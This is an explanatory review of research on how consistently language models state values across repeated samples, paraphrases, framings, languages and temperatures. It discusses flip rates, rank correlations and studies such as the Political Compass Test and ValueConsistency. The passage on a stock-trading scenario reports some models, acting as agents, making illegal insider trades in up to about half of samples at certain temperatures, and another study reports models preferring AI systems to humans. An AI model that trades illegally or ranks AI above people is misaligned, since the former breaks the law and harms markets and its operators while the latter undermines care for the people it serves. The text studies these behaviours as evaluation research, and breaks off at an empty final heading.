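# Consistency of language models' stated values across samples, paraphrases and framings

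## How a model states a value, and what consistency means

Large language models will answer questions about right and wrong, about politics, and about which of two outcomes they would prefer. A *stated value* is the position a model expresses in such an answer, whether or not the model holds that value. Many researchers treat these answers as evidence of values the model does hold. They are assuming that the model would give much the same answer if the question were repeated, reworded, translated, or asked after a different conversation. A model's stated values are consistent to the extent that this assumption is true.

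Consistency matters in practice because a company runs a popular model many times. An *instance* is one run of a model with its own *context*, all the text the model takes as input at that moment. Every instance of a model uses the same weights, the numbers fixed by training. The *fleet* is all the instances of one model running in deployment. People who test a model question a few instances to draw conclusions about the fleet.

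*Where is the Mind?* (Chalmers, 2026) divides these units more finely, into the model (an abstract function, fixed by its architecture and weights), physical instances, virtual instances and threads. The model stays the same throughout a conversation, while an instance changes as the conversation grows. One conversation can also move between machines in different states, or between two models when the company's software routes some requests to a slower reasoning model. A thread is the series of virtual instances that handle such a conversation in turn. Of these units, the virtual instance is closest to what testers sample. Routing can mislead testers, because two answers from one chatbot may come from different sets of weights.

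### From weights to an answer

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a language model as a conditional probability distribution, P(next token | all tokens so far), where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model's weights determine the probability of every possible next token. Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text so far, and repeats until the answer is complete.

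If a question allows only "yes" or "no", a model might give "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" a probability of 0.1. These probabilities depend on both the model's weights and the prompt. Each answer is a single sample from them, so about one in ten will be "no".

*Temperature* sets how random the draw is. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "yes" stays at 0.9. At 0.5 it rises to about 0.99, and at 2 it falls to 0.75. At zero the software always takes the most likely token, so "yes" should come out every time.

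In practice, even temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post from an AI company, traces the main cause to server load. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so they round sums (with three digits, 1230 plus 23.4 comes to 1250), and the order in which they add numbers affects the rounding. A server handles requests in batches whose size depends on how many other people are sending requests, and the batch size changes the order of the additions. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied, and all the text after that token may then differ.

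Testers often cannot change the temperature of recent models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets temperature to a non-default value returns an error on Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. Users of OpenAI's developer forum reported a similar restriction in the thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*. These models can also write out reasoning before they answer, and on Claude Opus 5.5 a tester cannot switch this off. The probability of "yes" is then an average over all the lines of reasoning the model might have produced, weighted by how likely each one was. Testers cannot read that average off the first token of the answer, so they have to estimate it by asking the question many times.

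Two instances of one model with the same context have the same probabilities of giving each answer, but they can still disagree by chance. They can also disagree because a different system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or earlier conversation changes those probabilities. Taking more samples of a single prompt averages out chance variation but cannot show the effect of context. Copies of an AI agent also vary in how much context they share. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that whoever makes the copy may carry over only the weights, the weights and the system prompt, or the entire conversation so far.

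### What testers change

Studies of consistency hold the weights fixed and vary something else. Whether an unchanged answer is the right result depends on what they vary.

| Change | What the tester does | Should the answer stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Sends the identical prompt again in a fresh context | Yes, apart from chance |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the question and keeps its meaning | Yes |
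| Framing | Puts the same decision with another emphasis or polarity, such as "approve" against "oppose" | The position should, though "yes" may have to become "no" |
| Language | Translates the question | Yes, with some allowance for imperfect translation |
| Related question | Asks something else on the same topic | Often, but not always |
| Preceding conversation | Puts other text before the question | Only if that text has no bearing on the question |

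Resampling repeats the same prompt, so if the model and its settings are unchanged, the probabilities of its possible answers are practically identical each time, and the test measures only how concentrated they are. Changes to the prompt, such as paraphrases or different framings, can shift those probabilities.

Paraphrase looks like the cleanest of these, provided the rewording keeps the meaning. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, checked their English paraphrases by hand and removed a few that had slightly changed the question. One pair asked whether the government *should* provide a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants and whether doing so was its *responsibility*. A person could say yes to the first and no to the second, so a changed answer to a pair like that is weak evidence of inconsistency.

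Answers to related questions can differ even more without being inconsistent. Moore and colleagues give the example of euthanasia, which someone might oppose morally without wanting the law to forbid it. They also compare multiple-choice answers with open-ended ones, and expect these to agree. A model that chooses "yes" should argue for the same side in an essay on the same question.

When a question's framing changes, the tester has to score the position the model takes rather than the word it answers with. A model that answers "yes" to both "Do you approve of the policy?" and "Do you oppose the policy?" has contradicted itself. The order of the options raises a similar problem. When a tester swaps the options in a *forced choice* (a question that allows only listed answers, usually two), the model should still pick the same option. If it keeps picking whichever option comes first, testers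 call this an *order effect*.

Consistency is hardest to judge when the preceding conversation varies. If a user has just explained that a patient refused treatment while of sound mind, the model's answer about that patient should take the refusal into account. If the user has been asking about something unrelated, such as pasta, the answer should not change. And if the user has told the model to argue like a libertarian, a new answer shows that the model follows instructions, as its makers intended. A study that combines these cases will report a rate of change that nobody can interpret.

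### Measuring a change of answer

The simplest measure is the *flip rate*, the share of compared pairs of prompts or samples whose answers differ. For example, a tester could word one question in three ways, sample each wording ten times, and compare the answers in pairs.

| Phrasing | "Yes" out of 10 | Majority answer | Flip rate between samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | Yes | 20% |
| B | 9 | Yes | 20% |
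| C | 2 | No | 36% |

Ten samples make 45 pairs. Under phrasing A, the single "no" disagrees with nine "yes" answers, which gives 9 flips in 45 pairs, or 20%. Under phrasing C, two "yes" answers each disagree with eight "no" answers, which gives 16 flips, or 36%. The answer is fairly stable within any one phrasing, and a tester who used only phrasing A would report that the model says "yes" nine times in ten. Across phrasings, A and B have the same majority answer but C has the opposite one, so the majority flips in two of the three pairs of phrasings.

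*Within-prompt variation* is the variation among repeated answers to one prompt. *Between-prompt variation* is the variation among the average answers to different prompts. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the thirty answers have an average of 0.67 and a total variance of 0.222. The within-prompt variance is 0.113 and the between-prompt variance is 0.109, so about half of the disagreement in this small data set comes from the wording. If wording had no effect, chance would produce a between-prompt variance of about 0.01 with ten samples per phrasing.

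At temperature zero, a model can give the same answer every time a prompt is repeated and still change its answer when the prompt is reworded. If the true probabilities match the table, a tester would get "yes", "yes" and "no" for the three phrasings and, barring rounding errors, would get the same answers on every repeat. Within-prompt variation would be zero, but the flip rate between phrasings would still be two in three.

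Flip rates also ignore the size of a change. A drop from 51% "yes" to 49% counts as a flip because the majority answer changes, while a drop from 99% to 51% doesn't count. For this reason, researchers who can see a model's probabilities sometimes compare them directly, as Moore and colleagues do.

For preferences over a list of outcomes, the usual measure is a *rank correlation*, which compares two orderings of the same items. It equals 1 when the orderings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs that both orderings place the same way round, minus the number they place oppositely, divided by the total number of pairs. If a rewording swaps two neighbours in a list of four outcomes, five of the six pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Spearman's rho is based on how far each item moves, and is 0.8 for the same swap. Ajayi,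 Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, use both to check whether a second model puts seven versions of a statement in the order they intended. Neither measure reflects how strongly the model favours one item over the next. In a long list, the correlation can also be near 1 even when the one pair somebody cares about is reversed.

### Many characters or one set of values

Ajayi and colleagues set two accounts of language models against each other, and studies of consistency bear on both.

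Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chatbot never commits to a single character. At each point, the model can continue as any of a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and each new word narrows that range. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object at the start and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot produces answers that fit its earlier ones, with no object behind them unless it has written one down somewhere. This can be tested by playing to the end, asking for the object, and then regenerating the last reply. Sometimes the new reply names a different object that fits all the earlier answers just as well. Shanahan and colleagues think the same holds for the character a chatbot plays, with no true voice underneath.

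If they are right, a model's answer to a moral question depends on which characters still fit the context, and a different opening may well produce a different answer. But they are discussing the base model, before the further training that turns it into a commercial assistant. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) keep the idea that early training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and add that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. A narrower range of characters should make answers more consistent, but only tests can show how much the range has narrowed.

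The other account comes from *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models many forced choices between pairs of outcomes. They concluded that the models' preferences form a coherent ranking, more so in larger models, and take this as evidence that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". On this view, an occasional answer that doesn't fit the ranking is noise around a real preference.

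The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Mazeika and colleagues treat a preference as a probability and estimate it by pooling answers across repeated samples and both orders of the options. The pooled ranking can be perfectly orderly even when individual answers vary. People can therefore rely on the pooled figure for a model's average leaning, but not to predict what the next instance will answer in a context the test never covered.

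### Why consistency falls short of a value

Valuing something roughly means favouring it across the circumstances where it is at stake. If a model defends free speech when a question is worded one way and opposes it when the same question is worded another way, its answers depend on the wording, and there is little reason to think it has a view on free speech. Moore says in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024) that when we call a person biased, we expect them to behave similarly in a variety of circumstances. Moore and colleagues therefore assume that consistency is necessary for having a value.

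The consistency condition has to be a matter of degree, because people's judgments also shift with framing and we don't conclude that people have no values. It also matters who is supposed to hold the value. If answers are steady within each conversation but differ between conversations, that is evidence against the model holding the value, but the instance in each conversation, or the character it is playing, could still hold one.

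Consistent answers are not enough to show that a model holds a value, because simpler mechanisms can produce them. A model that always picks option A, regardless of its content, will pass any resampling test. So will a model that repeats a stock reply learned in training. *How to Count AIs* notes that two instances might behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one. Ajayi and colleagues object that it is easy to fit a utility function (a score for each outcome that predicts the choices) to a fixed set of answers, and that the real test is whether the preferences carry over to new cases. For example, a model that prefers A to B should usually also prefer an improved version of A to B.

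A consistent value can still be a bad one. Mazeika and colleagues report cases in which models preferred AI systems to humans. Ajayi and colleagues hold that trust in an autonomous agent requires its values to be within an acceptable range and to fit together from one choice to the next. An agent with steady but vicious values is dangerous even though it is predictable, and if an agent's choices each look acceptable but are unrelated to one another, they give no basis for predicting what it will do next.

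Moore told Stanford HAI that people often want a model to represent a spread of views on contested questions, so consistent answers are not always the aim. Suppose a developer builds a model to take one side of a dispute 60% of the time and the other side 40%. Two samples of the same prompt would then disagree 48% of the time, as they would if the model had the same split unintentionally. Rewording the question helps to distinguish the two cases, because a deliberate split should stay the same across paraphrases. Within-prompt variation would then be high and between-prompt variation close to zero.

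## Asking the same question again

Sending a model the same prompt many times shows how often it gives each answer. Many testers set the temperature to zero to remove randomness, but this also hides how evenly the answers would split.

### What temperature zero hides

Suppose one model answers "yes" to a moral question 99% of the time at temperature 1, and another answers "yes" 51% of the time. At temperature 0, both should answer "yes" on every repeat and get a perfect score for repeatability. Over a thousand conversations at temperature 1, the first would answer "no" about 10 times and the second about 490 times.

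Even at temperature zero, the rounding errors described earlier can change an output. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration by Thinking Machines in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different completions. When engineers changed the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected it, all 1,000 runs matched.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how far rounding moves each word's probability. They ran four small open models 50 times on each prompt, batching it with other prompts. About 90% of the probabilities moved by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% moved by as much as 5%. The large movements occurred where the probability was between about 0.2 and 0.8.

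The reason is how a model turns scores into probabilities. If two possible words have scores z₁ and z₂, the probability of the first is p = 1/(1 + e^−(z₁ − z₂)). A small change in the score difference moves p by about p(1 − p) times that change. This multiplier is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.0099 when p is 0.99, so the same rounding error moves an even split about 25 times as far as a 99–1 split. If a one-word answer flips at temperature zero, the model was probably close to undecided. A steady answer is much weaker evidence of a strong preference, since a model with a 60–40 split would usually give the same answer despite rounding errors of this size.

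Fu and colleagues tested each model on a single processor, so large commercial systems may vary more. Longer replies also contain more near-ties. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), repeating the same prompt exactly at temperature zero produced distinct text in about 24% of runs with gpt-4o-mini and 9% with llama3.1-8b. These percentages measure differences in wording, and two differently worded replies can take the same position. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) adds that small differences compound across words and turns.

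### Repeated prompts and retold dilemmas

The largest test of repeatability is in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (Lee, 2026), a working paper from a nonprofit that Lee founded. Lee collected 366,120 forced choices from eight models at temperature zero. Most of the models were small or fast versions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano.

Each choice was between two items from a list of ten. One list held the basic human values in a theory by the psychologist Schwartz, such as security, tradition and power. The second held kinds of evidence, and the third held kinds of information source. Ten items make 45 pairs, which Lee crossed with seven professional fields, three levels of severity and three deadlines, for 2,835 conditions per list. Lee ran each condition five times on every model. That makes 340,200 choices across the three lists and eight models. Lee used the remaining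 25,920 to check consistency.

Lee had each model invent a dilemma that fitted the conditions and then make a choice, so the five variants of a condition were five different stories about the same conflict. Four models most often favoured universalism (concern for all people and for nature), and the other four favoured security. The choices also varied by field. In defence dilemmas, six of the eight models chose security over the competing value more than 95% of the time.

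Lee measured how consistent the value choices were in four of the seven fields. When Lee sent the same prompts again, 91.7% to 98.6% of the choices matched, depending on the model. The models made the same choice across all five stories about a conflict in only 57.4% to 69.2% of cases. Lee concludes that the instability comes mainly from framing and much less from random noise.

The conclusion holds, but the two ranges overstate the gap because the retest checks whether two answers agree, whereas the other measure requires all five to agree. If the five split four to one, six of the ten possible pairs still agree, and if they split three to two, four do. These counts are enough to put limits on the pairwise figure.

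| Measure | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt sent twice, both choices agree | 91.7% | 98.6% |
| Five stories, all five choices agree | 57.4% | 69.2% |
| Five stories, average agreement between two choices (calculated) | 74–83% | 82–88% |

Even the most favourable figure for the retold dilemmas, 88%, is below the worst retest figure.

A model that makes the same choice each time it sees a prompt may still not be robust to changes in that prompt. Repeating the prompt keeps its incidental details fixed, so a retest cannot show whether one of them determined the choice. When a new story changed those details, the choice reversed in many cases.

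Not every reversal is an inconsistency, though. Security might mean stopping an attack in one story and keeping a door locked in another, so a person with settled values could choose differently in the two. Lee acknowledges that a model may also look more consistent than it would on dilemmas written by someone else, because it may invent stories that suit its usual preference. Lee has not released the scenario texts, so it is hard to tell how much either effect matters.

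Lee reports that at least three of the five choices agreed in every case, and takes this as confirmation that the models have genuine preferences. But with two options, at least three of five choices must always agree, so random choices would give the same result. Lee also describes a gap of three to four weeks before the retest, yet dates all the results between 16 March and 10 April 2026. Lee added two of the models on 9 and 10 April, so their retests cannot have followed that schedule.

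Choices between security and universalism changed most often, while choices between hedonism and universalism hardly changed. Lee attributes this to how close the values are in Schwartz's theory. A simpler explanation is that seven of the eight models favored security and universalism over all other values, so the choice between these two was close and a small change in the story could reverse it.

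### Temperature and the ranking of models

Didenko and colleagues compared temperature directly with other influences on models' answers. Their test has 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible options. Half the scenarios measure how far a model leans towards secular rather than religious authority, and the other half measure whether it favours personal freedom and equality over obedience. A model's score is the share of its answers that favour the secular or freedom side.

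Twenty models answered every scenario at least 30 times at temperature zero. The models' agreement with themselves ranged from 91.7% to 100%, with a median near 99.5%, and six models never changed an answer. The repeats therefore added almost no information. Most models gave about 6,750 answers each, but the median model's answers carried only about as much information as 227 independent ones, roughly one per scenario.

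Didenko and colleagues then retested eleven of the models at the temperature their makers recommend, and again in Russian translation, to check whether each change altered the models' ranking. They also compared rankings across scenario themes (such as family or work) and across the roles given to the model (advising, acting as an agent, choosing for someone else or judging another person's behaviour). Themes and roles involve different scenarios, so even perfectly stable models would not rank identically across them. The table therefore gives the average rank correlation as a share of the highest value the design could produce, using the same eleven models throughout.

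| What changed | Freedom against obedience | Secular against religious |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Language | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Theme | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Role | 0.63 | 0.57 |

Changing the temperature barely affected the ranking, and none of the eleven models' scores changed by a statistically significant amount. The ranking changed most when the model's role changed. Across all twenty models, 57% of answers were at the secular or freedom end when the model acted as an agent, compared with 80% when it judged someone else's behaviour.

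Didenko and colleagues tested reasoning mode on only five models and left it out of the ranking analysis, so the table omits it. The models made the same choice with reasoning on as with it off in 90% to 97% of cases. This agreement is high, but up to one answer in ten still changed.

Each score averages about 112 scenarios, so these results are weak evidence about any single answer. If a model chooses the freedom option 60% of the time in one scenario and 40% in another, temperature zero turns these into 100% and 0%, and the average stays at 50%. The order of the options could also make models look steadier than they are. Didenko and colleagues kept the order fixed, and the secular or freedom option came second in 91.5% of the scenarios whose options they could classify automatically. A model that favoured second options would get a stable score at any temperature. They report no substantial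 order effect in a pilot, but they no longer have its sample size or list of models.

### A scenario in which temperature mattered

Temperature had a far larger effect in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026). The experiment used a published scenario in which a model working as a stock-trading agent has the chance to trade illegally on inside information. It ran seven models at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, with 300 samples at each setting, and measured how often the model made the trade.

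Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never or almost never traded illegally at any temperature. Mistral Small 3.2 did so in 59% to 76% of samples, slightly less often as the temperature rose. Qwen3 235B's rate rose from 1.7% at temperature zero to about 30% at 0.7 and above. DeepSeek V3.1's rate rose from 5.3% at temperature zero to 53.3% at 0.6, then fell at higher temperatures. Someone who tested DeepSeek only at temperature zero would have greatly underestimated how often it trades illegally at 0.6.

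A single yes-or-no draw cannot produce DeepSeek's pattern, because raising the temperature moves the probability of the less likely word steadily towards 50%, without a peak. But an agent writes many words before it acts, and an unlikely word early on can lead to a different decision later. This may be why temperature mattered so much more here than in GYROval, where models only had to pick an option. DeepSeek's next version, V3.2, was among the eleven models whose GYROval scores hardly changed.

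The experiment also recorded an action rather than a stated opinion. A model could trade on inside information and still say, if asked, that insider trading is wrong. The 48-point shift therefore shows that temperature can change what an agent does in one scenario, but it is only indirect evidence about the values the agent would state.

Libert and colleagues also repeated the 300-sample runs six times at a fixed temperature and found differences of 3–10 percentage points between runs. They interpret this as noise that lowering the temperature does not remove, but ordinary sampling error may explain much of it. With 300 samples, a rate of 50% has a standard error of 2.9 points. Six runs would then typically differ by about 7 points from lowest to highest, and a gap of at least 10 points would occur by chance more than one time in ten. At a rate of 5%, the standard error is 1.3 points and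 the typical gap is about 3.

Libert and colleagues do not say whether "3–10 points" is the gap between the lowest and highest run or a standard deviation. Chance could explain nearly all of a gap that size, but a standard deviation of 10 points is more than three times what chance would produce. Sampling error cannot explain the 48-point rise, which is about fifteen times the standard error of the difference between the two rates.

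At temperature zero, about 16 of DeepSeek's 300 samples (5.3%) ended in an illegal trade. If all 300 had been identical, the rate would have been 0% or 100%, so the outputs varied enough to change the decision.

### When more repeats stop helping

A tester with a fixed budget has to choose between repeating a prompt and writing new ones. If B is the between-prompt variance, W the within-prompt variance, k the number of prompts and n the number of samples of each, the error variance of the overall average is roughly B/k + W/(kn). Taking more samples per prompt reduces only the second term.

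In the earlier example of three phrasings with ten samples each, B was 0.109 and W was 0.113, which gives an error variance of 0.040. Raising the number of samples from ten to a hundred per phrasing would take 270 more answers and lower the error variance by only about 8%. Spreading the original thirty answers over six phrasings would lower it by about 45%, provided the new phrasings vary as much as the old ones.

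Didenko and colleagues cite an estimate by Žatuchin that supports the same conclusion. Increasing the number of repeats from one to twenty raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Repeating a prompt is still useful for measuring how often a model gives its less common answer to it, provided the tester samples at the temperature used in deployment.

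## Rewording survey questions and moving to related ones

Survey questions give a tester more control when measuring how much wording affects an answer, because the tester can change one phrase and leave the rest alone. Lee's retold dilemmas changed the whole story as well as the wording, which makes a reversal hard to interpret.

The best-known early study of this kind found that models' political answers were too unstable to count as opinions. Later studies found that larger models were much more consistent when a question was only reworded, but were still sensitive to the answer format, the language and the topic.

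### The Political Compass Test

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave ten models the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". The possible answers are "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Weighted sums of the answers place the respondent on two scales from −10 to +10, one from left to right on economic questions and the other from libertarian to authoritarian on social questions.

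Most of the models did not pick an answer when the prompt only listed the options. Three of the four GPT models never picked one, and the fourth did so once. Mistral 7B picked one most often, for 76% of the propositions. In a sample of 100 replies without a pick, 63 argued for both sides and 22 argued for one side.

Earlier studies had mostly avoided this problem by ordering the model to choose. Röttger and colleagues tried four such orders. The harshest said that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die if the model did not choose. The two GPT-4 versions still gave few or no usable answers. The Llama 2 models obeyed a plain order but stopped complying once the prompt included threats. A forced answer may therefore be one the model would rarely give an ordinary user.

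The paraphrase test used Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, the models that complied most often. Each proposition was presented with ten versions of an opening question. One version, for example, replaced "opinion" with "view" in "What is your opinion on the following proposition". Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant of the compass, but their positions moved by about three points, more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the compass test's 2020 chart. Mistral contradicted itself on 14 of the 62 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 23.

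These counts are strict, because a proposition counts as contradictory if even one of the ten wordings reverses the answer. A nine-to-one split means 20% of pairs of wordings produce different answers, and an even split means 56% do. GPT-3.5's flip rate over all 62 propositions was therefore roughly between 7% and 21%, and Mistral's between 5% and 13%. Most pairs of wordings produced the same answer, even in the study that contributed most to the case for instability.

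The largest change came from dropping the multiple-choice format. Röttger and colleagues asked the same two models to write a blog post, an opinion piece or something similar that took a clear stance on each proposition. Judged by each model's majority position across the prompts in each format, GPT-3.5 switched sides on 19 propositions and Mistral on 23. Every switch went from agreeing in multiple choice to disagreeing in free text.

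A real difference in political views would probably produce switches in both directions. The one-way pattern suggests that the models tended to agree when picking an option, to disagree when writing an essay, or both. Two of the researchers labelled 200 of the essays by hand and found that 79% of the essays disagreed with the proposition.

These results describe models from 2023. Röttger and colleagues thought more thorough training could plausibly make later models more consistent, and they advised researchers to limit claims about a model's values to the settings they had tested.

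### The ValueConsistency questions

Moore, Deshpande and Yang tested larger models on a much wider set of questions later in 2024. Their data set, ValueConsistency, has 8,005 questions on 335 topics, but these totals count every paraphrase and translation. Before translation, it has about 760 distinct questions on 180 topics, and most of the questions have five wordings. GPT-4 wrote the questions, which cover controversial topics (abortion, nuclear power) and uncontroversial ones (Thanksgiving, pandas) from the United States, China, Germany and Japan.

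The main results cover six chat models, including Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, and the base versions of several of them. The open models all had at least 34 billion parameters, because many smaller ones could not answer multiple-choice questions reliably. Moore and colleagues sent each prompt once, at temperature zero, and recorded the probability of each option. They compared these probabilities across paraphrases, related questions and languages, and between multiple-choice and open-ended answers.

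To compare two sets of probabilities they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which builds on a simpler quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) ln[P(c)/Q(c)], summed over the possible answers c

This is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as they separate, but it changes if P and Q trade places. The Jensen-Shannon divergence removes that asymmetry by comparing each distribution with their average, M:

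JS(P‖Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

For more than two answers, Moore and colleagues computed the centroid, the distribution closest on average to all of them. They measured a model's inconsistency as the average distance from its answers to that centroid.

They give a maximum of about 0.46 for a two-option question, which occurs when a model is certain of "yes" under one wording and certain of "no" under another. The centroid is then an even split, and the formula gives a divergence of 0.22 between it and each answer. The square root of that divergence is about 0.46. Taking the square root also gives their maximum of 0.56 for three options, so their scores appear to be square roots of the divergence. The table uses the square root for five pairs of answers.

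| Probability of "yes", first wording | Probability of "yes", second wording | Inconsistency (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.46 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.32 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.23 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.07 |
| 51% | 49% | 0.01 |

All five rows would count as flips, but the divergence distinguishes a firm reversal from a near-tie. However, a model that says "yes" with 60% probability under every wording also gets a perfect score, even though two instances of it would disagree 48% of the time. A low divergence shows that wording matters little, but it doesn't measure how often two instances will agree.

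### Euthanasia and women's rights

On related questions about controversial American topics, the chat version of Llama 3 had an average inconsistency of 0.19, compared with 0.12 for the base version and 0.29 for the people Moore and colleagues recruited. The chat version's inconsistency ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the topic, while the base version's varied much less. For example, the chat version scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights, while the base version scored about 0.2 on euthanasia and 0.1 on women's rights.

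Part of the contrast between the two topics comes from the questions. The euthanasia set asks whether euthanasia is morally acceptable, whether it should be legal, and whether people could misuse it if it were legal. Someone who supports legalisation might well expect some misuse, but a "yes" to the misuse question counts as opposition. The women's rights questions leave less room for mixed views, since they cover topics like equal pay and laws against workplace discrimination.

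"Yes" also counts as support in all four women's rights questions, but in only three of the five on euthanasia. A model that answered "yes" to everything would therefore score 0 on women's rights and close to the maximum on euthanasia. Moore and colleagues found that models lean towards "yes", but overall consistency barely changed when the analysis included only questions where "yes" meant support. Income inequality was also among the steadiest topics, even though "yes" counts as opposition in one of its questions. A tendency to say "yes" therefore explains at most part of the difference between topics.

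Llama 3 chat was more than twice as consistent across related questions on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones, while GPT-4o was only about 17% more consistent. An evaluation built from uncontroversial questions would make Llama 3 in particular look much more consistent than it is on controversial ones.

The base models' better scores may partly reflect weak opinions. A model that gives "yes" a probability near 50% on every question will have a low divergence on every topic, and Llama 3's base model roughly fits this pattern. Moore and colleagues did not test this explanation.

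The paper also contradicts itself about paraphrases. The text says that Llama 3 chat was about 33% less consistent across paraphrases than its base model, but a figure caption lists Llama 3 as the exception to the rule that base models are more consistent. The caption is probably right, because the same sentence in the text contrasts Llama 3 with "all other chat models", which were less consistent than their base models. That contrast makes sense only if Llama 3 chat was more consistent than its base model.

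### How the models compare with people

Moore and colleagues conclude that large models are at least as consistent as their human participants. But the participants gave single answers, while the models' scores came from probabilities. A person who leans slightly towards "yes" under one wording and slightly towards "no" under another is recorded as reversing completely, which scores 0.46. A model making the same small shift would score about 0.07 or less.

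Moore and colleagues acknowledge that this probably overstates human inconsistency. When they repeated the comparison using entropy, a measure of disorder, and counted only each model's most likely answer, the gap between people and models shrank.

The human sample was also small, with 84 people answering related questions, or about three for each of the 28 topics, and another 81 answering paraphrases. They were paid online workers who finished in a median of two and a half minutes, so carelessness may explain some of their contradictions, although they had passed attention checks.

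The study gives reasonable evidence that large models are not far less consistent than people, but it cannot show that they are more consistent. The claim that they are less consistent has no better support. Röttger and colleagues called models' instability "much more extreme" than people's, but they based this on earlier research into human surveys and did not put their own questions to people.

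### Translations and open-ended answers

Moore and colleagues asked the American questions in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, and found the models relatively consistent across languages. Within a single language, models were most consistent in English, even Yi, which a Chinese company developed.

The quality of the paraphrases may account for some of the English advantage. The hand check of the English paraphrases found only three that changed the meaning. For the other languages, bilingual annotators judged that all the paraphrases in a set had the same meaning for 69% of the sets overall, and for only 64% of those on controversial Japanese topics.

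Open-ended answers were somewhat less consistent than multiple-choice ones. For the open-ended answers, the models wrote a paragraph of arguments about each question, and Llama 3 judged which side the paragraph favoured. Across related questions, Yi was 27% more consistent in multiple-choice answers than in open-ended ones, and a Japanese model from Stability AI was 57% more consistent. Llama 2 showed the opposite pattern, with a 20% difference. These differences seem smaller than the switches in the Political Compass study, but the two studies tested different models and used different measures.

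### Changing the format of a survey

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reached a much more negative conclusion about five large models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They studied *cultural alignment*, the idea that a model's answers resemble those of people in a particular country. They tested whether the answers are stable, whether answers on some issues predict answers on others, and whether a prompt can make a model answer like people from a chosen country.

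The stability test used 180 questions with four-point scales from international surveys. One change reversed the order of the scale, and another varied whether the model had to reply with a number or with the full text of an option. These changes often shifted the average answer by more than the standard deviation between the answers of 15 countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This benchmark makes the shifts seem larger than they are. One step on a four-point scale is 0.33, so 0.114 is about a third of a step. A country's figure also pools many people, and pooled figures differ much less than individuals do. Nobody answered the survey in both formats, so we can't tell from the study whether people would have shifted less.

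A second stability test avoided direct questions about values. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models rated 100 pairs of letters for each of six cultural dimensions. Khan and colleagues varied four things:

- whether the model compared the two letters or rated each alone
- whether it had to give reasons before its rating
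- how many points the scale had
- whether it acted as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach

Of the 24 combinations of dimension and change, 13 showed a difference at the 1% significance level. Asking for reasons first had the largest single effect, which was on the preference for long-term over short-term orientation, but it had almost no effect on attitudes to hierarchy. Some of these changes are known to affect people too. Khan and colleagues chose the first change partly because people judge two things differently when they see them side by side.

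Khan and colleagues tested whether some issues predict others by having models answer a 24-question survey as if they were from each of 65 countries. They grouped the countries by their scores on all six of the survey's dimensions, then regrouped them using fewer dimensions and measured how well the groupings matched. With only one or two dimensions, the match was close to chance.

However, the same was true of the human data, and the models' groupings were if anything slightly more predictable. The result is therefore a good reason not to judge a culture from a few issues, but it is weak evidence that models are less coherent than people. We can also learn little from it about the values the models state when speaking as themselves, because they were impersonating countries.

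Steering models toward a country's answers worked poorly. With a standard cultural prompt, the average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. Automatically optimised prompts reduced the ratio to 1.94. Pooling respondents brings countries closer together than single respondents would be, which may inflate both ratios. Moore and colleagues had found a related failure. When they told models to answer according to a named value such as "universalism", irrelevant value names changed the answers more than relevant ones.

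Khan and colleagues also re-examined a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on the country. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" for every pair. The forced ranking may still reflect a slight leaning that decides between nearly equal options, but it would not predict GPT-4o's answer when a neutral option is available.

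### Why the three studies disagree

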